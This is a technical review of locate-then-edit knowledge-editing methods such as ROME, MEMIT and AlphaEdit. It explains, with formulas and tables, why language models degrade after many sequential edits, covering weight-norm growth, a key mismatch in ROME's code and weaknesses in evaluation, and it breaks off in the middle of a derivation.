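# Weight-norm growth, ill-conditioning and interference as explanations of why edited language models degrade

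## How facts are edited into a model's weights and how damage is measured

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Some of the facts a model learns from its training text are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a country elects a new president. Retraining is expensive, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few new sentences tends to disturb unrelated behaviour. Since 2022 researchers have worked on cheaper techniques called locate-then-edit methods, which pick a weight matrix that seems to store a fact and use a formula to change that matrix. A single edit usually succeeds, but after hundreds or thousands in a row the model degrades, slowly at first and then often abruptly.

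Researchers have suggested that the damage occurs because the edited matrix grows too large, because it becomes ill-conditioned (it stretches some inputs far more than others), or because overlap between the stored facts makes the edits interfere with one another. All three explanations concern a single matrix and the formula that changes it.

### The feed-forward block as a store of keys and values

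A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately and adds its output to the hidden state. The block has two matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

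k = σ(W_in h), v = Wk

Here h is the normalized hidden state. The matrix W_in expands it into a longer vector k, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and W maps k back to the original length.

The idea that this block works as a memory comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). In their account, each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text, and a matching vector in the second matrix pushes the prediction towards certain next words. They sampled 160 rows from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 text passages that activated each row most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every row. One row, for example, responded to passages about television shows.

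Locate-then-edit methods are based on a coarser version of this idea, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. This version treats the whole vector k as a key and the whole vector v as the value that W returns for it. W is then a linear associative memory that maps a list of keys K to a list of values V, satisfying WK ≈ V with the smallest possible squared error. "Key" and "value" have this meaning from here on.

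To find out which block to edit, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored the original internal vectors at one place at a time. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6.

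### From a target value to a new matrix

An edit has two steps, which *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the false statement that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The first step changes no weights. At the last token of "Malaysia", gradient descent adjusts the vector that leaves the chosen block until the model continues "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The resulting vector is the target value, v_new. The key k is the vector that enters W at the same token, averaged over several texts with random openings so that the edit does not depend on one context. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Malaysia is a", so that the model still treats Malaysia as a country.

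In the second step the matrix itself changes. It should now return v_new for k, and its response to everything else should move as little as possible. Write δ = v_new − Wk for the residual, the gap between the target value and the present one, and ΔW for the change in the matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, state the problem in a form equivalent to this:

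minimize E‖ΔW k′‖² subject to ΔW k = δ

where k′ runs over the keys that ordinary text produces and E denotes the average. The average disturbance depends on the text only through the matrix C = E[k′k′ᵀ], because E‖ΔW k′‖² equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ΔW C ΔWᵀ. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to ΔW to zero. With a factor of 2 absorbed into Λ, this gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ, and since C is symmetric, ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting that back into the constraint gives Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) = δ, and therefore

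ΔW = (v_new − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. For any key, it adds a multiple of δ to the output. For another key k′, that multiple is (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so the edit leaves the output for k′ unchanged only when the numerator is zero.

C is the second-moment matrix of the keys, and it measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying an edit's key k by C⁻¹ shifts the update away from heavily used directions. Suppose keys had just two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean square 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so C = diag(100, 1). An edit with key (1, 1) then has C⁻¹k = (0.01, 1). It adds about 1% of δ to the value for the key (1, 0), which lies in the heavily used direction, and 99% of δ to the value for (0, 1). If C were the identity matrix, each value would change by half of δ.

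Meng and colleagues estimate C once, from 100,000 keys that the unedited model produces on Wikipedia text, counting every token and not just subject names. C therefore describes average text before any editing, and using it gives no special protection to the keys of recently inserted facts.

### Editing many facts together

ROME's constraint admits one fact at a time. In the method MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a compromise between old and new facts. Let K_0 hold the keys of stored facts, K_1 the keys of the new ones and V_1 their target values. MEMIT minimizes

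‖(W + Δ)K_0 − WK_0‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_1 − V_1‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Gupta and colleagues call the left-hand term preservation and the right-hand term memorization. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = R K_1ᵀ (C_0 + K_1K_1ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V_1 − WK_1

The columns of R are the residuals. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so C_0 stands in for K_0K_0ᵀ. It is the earlier matrix C multiplied by λ, which sets how much weight the old facts get; for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, λ is 15,000. For a single fact, the solution reduces to δ(C_0⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC_0⁻¹k), which is ROME's formula with a 1 added to the denominator. The new value therefore falls somewhat short of its target, and the shortfall grows with λ. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, the edited model kept unrelated facts and fluency better, but fewer edits succeeded.

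MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent finds a target for the hidden state at layer 8, and the algorithm then updates the layers from lowest to highest. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, δ, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. The GPT-J implementation caps the length of δ at three quarters of the length of the hidden state it modifies.

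Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, gave up the compromise and confined the update to directions that stored keys do not use. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of K_0K_0ᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the stored keys use it. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, put them side by side in a matrix Û, and form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying an update by P strips out everything along the directions in use. If the retained eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔP K_0 would be zero too and no stored value would move; since they are merely small, a little leaks through. The full update is

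Δ = R K_1ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K_1K_1ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update. K_p holds the keys of facts edited earlier. Neither of the older formulas originally included K_p.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) puts a separate coefficient on each term of MEMIT's objective. As the coefficient on memorization goes to infinity, the solution enforces the new facts exactly, as ROME does. As the coefficient on preservation goes to infinity, the solution confines the edit to the unused directions, as AlphaEdit does.

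### Sequential and batch editing

In batch editing, one update from the original weights W_0 takes in all the facts jointly. In sequential editing the facts arrive over time and each update starts from the result of the last:

W_n = W_(n−1) + ΔW_n

Many experiments combine batch and sequential editing by making a long series of updates with 100 facts in each. These experiments still count as sequential because every update after the first starts from weights that have already been edited.

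The difference between sequential and batch editing matters for two reasons. The residual for edit n is v_n − W_(n−1)k_n, and gradient descent finds v_n on a model that already carries n − 1 edits, so any distortion from earlier edits enters the later ones. Nothing in the update protects earlier edits, either, unless the formula includes their keys, as AlphaEdit's does through K_p. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. The number of new facts therefore cannot fully explain the failure, since the same matrices can hold several times as many when a single update adds them all.

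### Norm, singular values and condition number

A 2×2 matrix illustrates the quantities used in the competing explanations. Let W have 4 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies the first coordinate of any input by 4 and the second by 3. These factors are its singular values, and the two coordinate axes are its singular directions. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √(16 + 9) = 5. Its condition number κ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 4/3.

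Doubling every entry raises the norm to 10 and leaves κ unchanged. Replacing the 3 with 0.03 lowers the norm to about 4 but raises κ a hundredfold, to 133. The matrix now shrinks the second coordinate almost to zero, so recovering an input from an output would multiply small errors in that coordinate by about 33. The norm and the conditioning can therefore change independently, although an edit may well increase the norm and worsen the conditioning together.

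The matrices in a language model are neither diagonal nor square, but each one also stretches its input along perpendicular directions by its singular values, with a rotation before and after. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so a few large ones can account for most of it.

### Test facts and edit scores

Most experiments draw their facts from two datasets. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for their ROME experiments. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. For example, one record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It contains the prompt for the edit, two paraphrases of that prompt, and ten neighborhood prompts about other players who are linebackers and whose positions the edit should leave unchanged. The dataset uses false statements because the unedited model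 gives them low probability, so a successful edit is unlikely to reflect something the model would have said anyway.

The older dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), contains true facts in question form, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" Each question comes with rewordings and an unrelated question drawn at random. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited facts as questions, then tested them with sentences to complete, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The model failed to give the new answer in about 70% of cases.

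Three scores recur throughout the literature. On CounterFact they are all comparisons between two probabilities:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts.
- The neighborhood score, or specificity, is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the old answer, which is still correct there, remains more probable than the new one.

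Researchers often combine these scores in a harmonic mean. On zsRE the scores are stricter, since the right answer must be the model's top prediction. Researchers also measure fluency and consistency in text that the edited model writes freely. Fluency is the variety of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when the text repeats itself. Consistency is how similar the text is to Wikipedia articles that fit the new fact.

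### How a ruined model can pass

Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in the paper that introduced MEMIT, and their results show how little edit scores can reveal.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, for comparison | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
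| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, all edits together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

Fine-tuning has the highest efficacy in the table, but its fluency score reflects a complete failure to generate text. ROME's failure is less obvious. Its efficacy of 50 is what a coin toss would score, although it is well above the unedited model's 15. Its fluency has dropped only slightly, but a consistency of 3.3 means that the text has almost nothing to do with its supposed subject.

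The same pattern appears in newer models. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports that sequential MEMIT left Llama 3 with scores of 50.95 for efficacy, 50.95 for paraphrases and 49.05 for neighborhood prompts on CounterFact. On zsRE, where guessing scores close to zero, efficacy was 0.95, compared with 36.11 before any editing. The collapsed model's CounterFact scores match what a model would score if its output no longer depended on the prompt. Efficacy and neighborhood scores compare the same two answers in opposite directions, so such a model would score the same on edits and paraphrases, and its efficacy and neighborhood scores would add up to 100.

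Efficacy is a weak measure partly because the model never has to produce the answer itself. The usual test, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes it, feeds in the old and new answers and checks which has the lower loss (the model's average error in predicting the answer's tokens). Stricter tests can have a related flaw called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and reads off the model's prediction for every answer token in a single pass, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with letting the model generate its own answer and found that every editing method did worse without teacher forcing, with the weaker methods losing the most.

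Specificity on zsRE is also a poor test for damage. Meng and colleagues found that seven editing methods all scored between 23.2 and 24.9 on it after single edits to GPT-2 XL, close to the unedited model's 24.2, although several of them did badly on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. A question drawn at random is seldom close enough to the edited fact to be affected. Fluency and consistency are unreliable too. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) points out that a collapsed model may write text with little repetition, that a healthy one may stray far from the reference article, and that averages over many test cases can hide the few in which an edit destroyed the model.

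Researchers therefore also test general ability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests: judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They ran each task on 200 examples at intervals during editing. Gupta and colleagues' 2025 experiments added MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and *Moir* (2026) pairs MMLU with GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, takes less computation to check. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses it as a proxy for collapse, citing earlier evidence that high perplexity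 is associated with failure on other tasks.

These tests also detect damage well short of collapse. In Gupta and colleagues' 2024 experiments, ROME's efficacy on GPT-J stayed near 100% while the model's GLUE scores were already falling.

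## Slow forgetting followed by sudden collapse in edited models

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that GPT-J degraded in two phases as they edited it, and any explanation of why editing damages models has to account for both. Its GLUE scores first declined slowly, which they called gradual forgetting. Then a single edit left it unable to recall earlier edits, accept new ones or perform any of the GLUE tasks, which they called catastrophic forgetting, or collapse.

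### Two phases in GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning trains the same layer that ROME edits but limits how much any weight can change. Without that limit, fine-tuning degraded the model immediately. The researchers drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated within a sample, so that no edit could contradict an earlier one. They inserted the facts one at a time. Every ten edits or so, they counted how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and tested it on four GLUE tasks.

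With ROME, the neighborhood score and GLUE performance fell gradually while the number of forgotten edits rose. All three then worsened sharply at the same time, after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. After that, GPT-J completed a sentence about the network that airs *The Tonight Show* with "CBS" over and over, and one about the language people use in Kentucky with "Finnish".

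MEMIT lasted longer, collapsing after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT2-XL. The GPT-J figure comes from one sample that Gupta and colleagues extended to 2,000 facts. Before the collapse, MEMIT forgot about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. GPT-J mostly kept its GLUE scores until it collapsed, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before then.

Constrained fine-tuning shows that a model can forget most of its earlier edits without collapsing. It never caused a collapse in these runs, but its results were hardly better. The method inserted every new fact, but the model quickly lost the old ones and retained only a handful at any time, while its GLUE scores sank gradually.

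### Distance from the original weights

To find the source of the damage, Gupta and colleagues measured how far the edited layer's current weights, W_n, had moved from its original weights, W_0. They divided the Frobenius norm of W_n − W_0 by the number of neurons in the layer. With ROME, this distance rose slowly between sudden jumps, and each jump coincided with a burst of forgetting. With MEMIT, it rose slowly in all the edited layers for about 1,400 edits and then spiked.

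They explain this pattern as a loss of compatibility between layers. A transformer's layers are trained together, and each depends on the form of earlier layers' outputs. Editing changes only one layer, or a few. While the edited layer is still close to its original state, later layers can use most of its output, and the model loses ability slowly. Once the edited layer has changed too much, later layers can no longer use its output, and the model collapses.

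This fits the timing but does not explain why the distance should suddenly jump. ROME's formula is supposed to find the change that disturbs other outputs least, so it is unclear why one more ordinary fact should need a change hundreds of times larger than the last. A correlation between distance and damage also does not establish that distance causes the damage, although *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* and other work argue that growth in the matrix's norm does.

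Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, independently found the same staircase pattern after making 1,024 ROME edits to each of the two models. They called the slow rise "toxicity buildup" and the jumps "toxicity flash". By the end, the norm of the edited layer was hundreds of times its original value. When they repeated the experiment without the facts that caused the jumps, the total change was much smaller and accumulated evenly, but the models still declined steadily. The jumps and the slow rise are therefore at least partly separate problems.

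### Facts that ruin a model by themselves

When a model collapses after several hundred edits, the earlier edits might have weakened it until any further change would break it, or the last edit might have been enough to break it by itself. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took the facts at which ROME had broken a model and inserted each one separately into an unedited model.

The model collapsed anyway. Gupta and colleagues called these disabling edits. A single one moved the layer by 3.3×10⁻⁴ on average, about 400 times as far as a normal edit (8.2×10⁻⁷). ROME inserts the fact successfully, so a disabling edit would pass a test of efficacy alone. Hu and colleagues also saw their jumps when they made the same edits individually, and in informal trials the jumps occurred at the same facts when the order changed.

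MEMIT gave the opposite result. When Gupta and colleagues took the fact that had triggered a MEMIT collapse and inserted it first, the model survived, so the original collapse must have depended on the edits before it. They conjectured that MEMIT is more robust because it spreads each change over several layers. But Hu and colleagues argued that spreading the change partly hides the problem, since several of the layers that MEMIT edits would produce a jump if edited alone.

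*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* reports single ROME edits on CounterFact and counts a model as collapsed when its perplexity passes 1,000. Of the dataset's 21,919 facts, 77 collapsed GPT2-XL when edited, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B. The rate was about one fact in 285 for GPT2-XL and one in 260 for GPT-J. At those rates, a random sequence of edits would usually reach its first disabling edit within a few hundred steps, but the position would vary a great deal, as Gupta and colleagues saw with ROME. MEMIT's breaking points varied much less from sample to sample, as expected if the damage has to build up.

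In some sequences, a disabling edit will occur very early. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that ROME on GPT2-XL had lost every earlier edit by the 25th edit, while MEMIT on GPT-J kept all of its edits throughout the same test. An early disabling edit would produce the ROME result, but one short run cannot confirm that this was the cause.

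The choice of facts still matters for MEMIT. *The Butterfly Effect* pooled the disabling facts for the three models, 107 in all, and inserted them in sequence. With MEMIT, these edits raised Llama 2's perplexity from 37 to about 68,500, while 107 normal facts raised it only to about 100. Facts that don't collapse a model when MEMIT inserts them singly may therefore still lead to collapse sooner than others when inserted in sequence. GPT2-XL did not collapse when MEMIT inserted the same 107 facts, but only 23 of the edits succeeded.

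### Two different keys in ROME's code

Two groups traced ROME's disabling edits to the same fault in its published code. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) first looked for a flaw in the optimization problem that ROME solves, but found none that would explain such large updates. They then compared ROME's formula with its code.

The formula uses the averaged key k throughout. The program uses it in some places and, in others, the key from the bare prompt, with no random opening in front of it. Writing k_u for the bare key, the program computes

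ΔW = (v_new − Wk_u)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k_u)

The denominator in the correct formula, kᵀC⁻¹k, is always positive and is small only if the key is small. The program's denominator depends on how closely two different vectors align, so it can be close to zero when they point in unrelated directions.

A small example shows why such an edit both succeeds and ruins the model. Let C be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k_u = (0.01, 0.3). The denominator is 0.01, so for any key, the update adds the residual δ to the output, scaled by 100 times the key's first coordinate. For the bare prompt, whose key is k_u, the scale is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which gives exactly the intended change. For any key whose first coordinate is 1, the update adds 100δ. The model therefore returns the new fact for the test prompt, but many of its other outputs are wildly wrong.

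In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the fraction's numerator and denominator separately. On GPT2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal facts and 0.04 for facts that caused collapse. On GPT-J, the averages were 12.78 and 0.04. The numerators differed by about a factor of two. These averages imply updates roughly 500 times larger than normal on both models, close to the 400-fold difference in distance that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found.

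Both groups then fixed the code by using the averaged key everywhere. Yang and colleagues call their version C-ROME, and the version in *Rebuilding ROME* is r-ROME. The table gives the C-ROME results for facts that had caused collapse. The perplexities are the worst among those facts, and the last two columns give the share of edits that succeeded.

| Model | Perplexity, unedited | After ROME | After C-ROME | Success, bare prompt | Success, with text in front |
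|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 68.77 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 | 5.19% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 49.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 | 30.59% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.18 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 | 18.65% | 91.27% |

The repair removes the collapse almost completely, but on these facts most edits no longer work on the bare prompt. This also follows from the example above, because with k in both places the update adds all of δ for the averaged key and only 0.01δ for k_u. Yang and colleagues put a random text in front of the prompt when they tested the model. This makes the edit work, but anyone who uses the model afterwards has to add such a text too, and success on reworded prompts remained low, at 17% to 33%.

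*Rebuilding ROME* also tested the reverse repair, using the bare key everywhere (p-ROME). On 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, p-ROME and r-ROME both did slightly better overall than the original code. Using the same key throughout the formula seems to matter more than which key is used.

### Why the first word matters

For most facts, the bare and averaged keys are similar enough that the fault does no harm. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the facts whose edits disable GPT2-XL and GPT-J have a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. ROME reads the key at the subject's last token, so for these facts the bare key comes from the first token of the whole text, while the averaged key never does because random openings are placed before the subject.

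First tokens have unusual keys in these models. In the layer of GPT2-XL that ROME edits, their keys lay on average 0.578 from the centre of their cluster, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the disabling prompts, the keys shifted to lie among the normal ones. A token in this type of model can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can draw only on itself. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is part of the cause. They found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can draw on every other.

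They also tested whether position encoding was responsible by giving the first token the second token's encoding. On GPT2-XL, this cut the average perplexity after edits that disable the model from about 19,900 to 1,400. On GPT-J it barely helped, so position encoding cannot be the whole cause.

The newer models Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 happen to avoid this fault because they place a special marker at the start of the text, so no subject is ever the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, ROME made these models collapse too. Even with the marker, editing any one of 21 facts disables Llama 2. The subjects of these facts end in a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr.". C-ROME prevents the collapse, but nobody has explained why the keys for these subjects differ.

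The facts that Hu and colleagues listed for GPT-J fit the pattern, since all nine prompts open with a single-word subject, such as Germany, Spain or iPhone. Hu and colleagues blamed the choice of layer, because they observed that for these facts the key in the layer ROME edits was several orders of magnitude smaller than usual. They proposed choosing a different layer for each fact. C-ROME and r-ROME remove the jumps while keeping the original layer, so a badly chosen layer is not needed to explain them.

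In a 2026 replication, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried three facts on GPT2-XL that nobody had examined before:

- Moving China to Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, raised perplexity about 50 times. The denominator and the norm of the update were both about three orders of magnitude away from their normal values of around 10.
- An edit to a prompt that begins with "Sri Lanka", a subject of more than one token, left all the measures normal.
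- So did an edit to "The capital of Germany is", where the one-token subject comes in the middle.

The edit about China was also normal with r-ROME. Three examples are too few to tell how often the rule holds, but the subject's length and position vary separately across them, and both affected the result as predicted.

### Collapse that the repair does not prevent

After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the original ROME had an efficacy of 62.4 and a neighborhood score of 52.1, not far from chance. r-ROME raised efficacy to 97.9 but the neighborhood score only to 59.5. When each of the same 5,000 edits was made to a fresh model, the neighborhood score was 80.6. The accumulation of edits thus lowered it by about 21 points, without any disabling edit. *Rebuilding ROME* acknowledges that general ability still declines at scale and that the updates keep growing. r-ROME therefore prevents the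 sudden jumps but not the gradual forgetting.

The repair also cannot explain MEMIT's collapse. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula divides by 1 + kᵀC_0⁻¹k, which is always at least 1, so no single fact can cause a division by zero. This is probably a simpler explanation for MEMIT's lack of disabling edits than the fact that it spreads changes across layers. But it makes the later spike in MEMIT's distance harder to explain, because the formula is stable for any one fact and becomes unstable only after hundreds or thousands of them. Yang and colleagues explicitly left collapse from accumulated edits for later research.

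The same two phases appear in current work on larger and newer models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100, and tested the model after every round. Edit scores and GLUE scores stayed stable in the early rounds, fell rapidly after the tenth and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. Because the study used MEMIT rather than ROME, ROME's fault could not have contributed to this decline.

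The breaking point differs a good deal between models, even with the same method:

| Method | Model | Edits before collapse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original code | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | 100 to 1,000 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | about 1,400 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | about 4,000 | Gupta and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | between 1,000 and 2,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
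| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B Instruct | about 2,000 | *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 1,000 or fewer | Anand |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 or fewer | Anand |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | more than 1,000 | Anand |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues inserted one fact at a time and others used batches. The last three rows come from *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026). Anand used published settings, except that he estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. After 1,000 edits, MMLU had fallen to 0.24 for MEMIT on Mistral and 0.28 for AlphaEdit on Qwen (guessing scores 0.25), though edit success was still 1.00 in these runs. MMLU for MEMIT on Qwen fell only from 0.628 to 0.605, and Anand saw no pattern in which pairings of method and model avoided collapse.

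Even the surviving model had lost more than its MMLU score suggests. Anand asked it about unedited facts and gave it three retrieved documents for each question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. The unedited Qwen answered 59% of the questions correctly, and the MEMIT-edited one 45%. So a model can be well into the gradual phase while its general ability looks almost intact.

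## The case that growing weight norms cause the damage

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that an edited layer drifts away from its original weights before a model collapses, but they could not explain in detail how drift in one layer disables the rest. Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams at Berkeley offer a mechanism. Editing increases the norm of the edited matrix, which makes its output vectors longer, and those vectors gradually outweigh what the other layers contribute. On this account, gradual forgetting is the early stage of an imbalance between layers, and collapse comes when the edited layers supply nearly everything the model uses to predict the next word.

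### Norms that rise with every update

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MEND. PMET is closely related to MEMIT. MEND, unlike the other three, uses a separate trained network to predict how the weights should change. In GPT2-XL, ROME changes layer 17, MEMIT and PMET change layers 13 to 17, and MEND changes layers 45 to 47, near the output.

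In every case the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices kept rising, while the rest of the model did not change. Performance on eight tasks, including MMLU, fell over the same period. MEND ruined the model within about 100 edits, so the researchers had to test the model every 5 edits instead of every 20.

The second paper, Gupta and colleagues' *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (also titled *Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization*), introduced a method called ENCORE. The paper extends the measurements to 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both edit layers 4 to 8 of this model. The norms of the edited matrices increased with every update, and by the end they had grown to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

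A rising norm is weak evidence by itself, because almost any series of changes produces one. For an update ΔW,

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The norm can fall only if this middle term is negative enough to outweigh the last one, which means that the update has to undo part of what is already there. In a matrix with tens of millions of entries, an update unrelated to the existing weights has a middle term close to zero, so the norm goes up. The case therefore depends on how large the growth is and on what it does to the rest of the model. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), which also tracked the size of the layer that ROME edits in GPT2-XL, attributes the loss of general ability to noise that moves the matrix away from its original state.

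### Importance hacking

Each attention module and feed-forward block adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum:

h_final = h_0 + (a_1 + … + a_L) + (m_1 + … + m_L)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, a_i and m_i are the outputs of the attention module and the feed-forward block in layer i, and L is the number of layers. The model normalizes this sum to a standard size before it computes the probabilities of the next token. Those probabilities therefore depend mainly on the direction of the sum, which long vectors influence more than short ones.

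If the output a of an edited layer grows by a factor t, the sum becomes s = ta + b, where b is everything else. Gupta and colleagues show that as t increases, the length of s approaches t‖a‖ and its direction approaches that of a. For example, if a has length 1, b has length 10, and the two are perpendicular, s points only about 6 degrees away from b at t = 1. At t = 10 it points halfway between them, and at t = 100 it is 84 degrees away from b, so the other layers hardly affect the prediction.

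Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". Nothing in MEMIT's objective rewards outputs with larger norms, but they help an edit succeed by letting the edited layers override whatever other layers retrieve about the same subject. The model then does worse on tasks that need those other layers.

To measure the effect, they ran the unedited and edited versions of Llama 3 on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. They recorded the length of the vector that each attention module and feed-forward block added, and calculated each length as a share of the total. Layer 8's feed-forward block accounted for 1% of the total in the unedited model. After 10,000 edits, its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. All the edited layers together accounted for 85% with MEMIT.

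These figures show that the edited layers come to dominate, at least under MEMIT. They also suggest that the growth in norm is only part of the reason. How much a larger matrix lengthens the outputs depends on which key coordinates the added weight multiplies. In the earlier example, ordinary keys have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean squares of 100 and 1. If both columns of W start with length 1, making the second column ten times longer raises the norm of W about sevenfold but makes the typical output only 1.4 times longer, because the second coordinate is usually small in ordinary keys.

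In Llama 3 the discrepancy goes the other way. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its outputs, so AlphaEdit's twofold growth should have raised layer 8's share to about 2%, but the measured share was 7%. If each of MEMIT's five edited layers began at about 1% and its outputs became ten times longer, the five together would make up about a third of the total, far short of 85%. Either the edits put much of the new weight in directions that ordinary text uses, or the keys entering these layers also grew, or the outputs of other layers shrank. The Frobenius norm cannot show which of these happened, because it ignores direction and describes one matrix at a time.

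### A penalty on the size of each change

If norm growth does the damage, limiting it should help. Gupta and colleagues added a third term to MEMIT's objective. In the notation used earlier, with R = V_1 − WK_1, they minimize

λ_p‖ΔK_0‖² + ‖ΔK_1 − R‖² + λ_n‖Δ‖²

The first two terms are MEMIT's, and the third penalizes large changes. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

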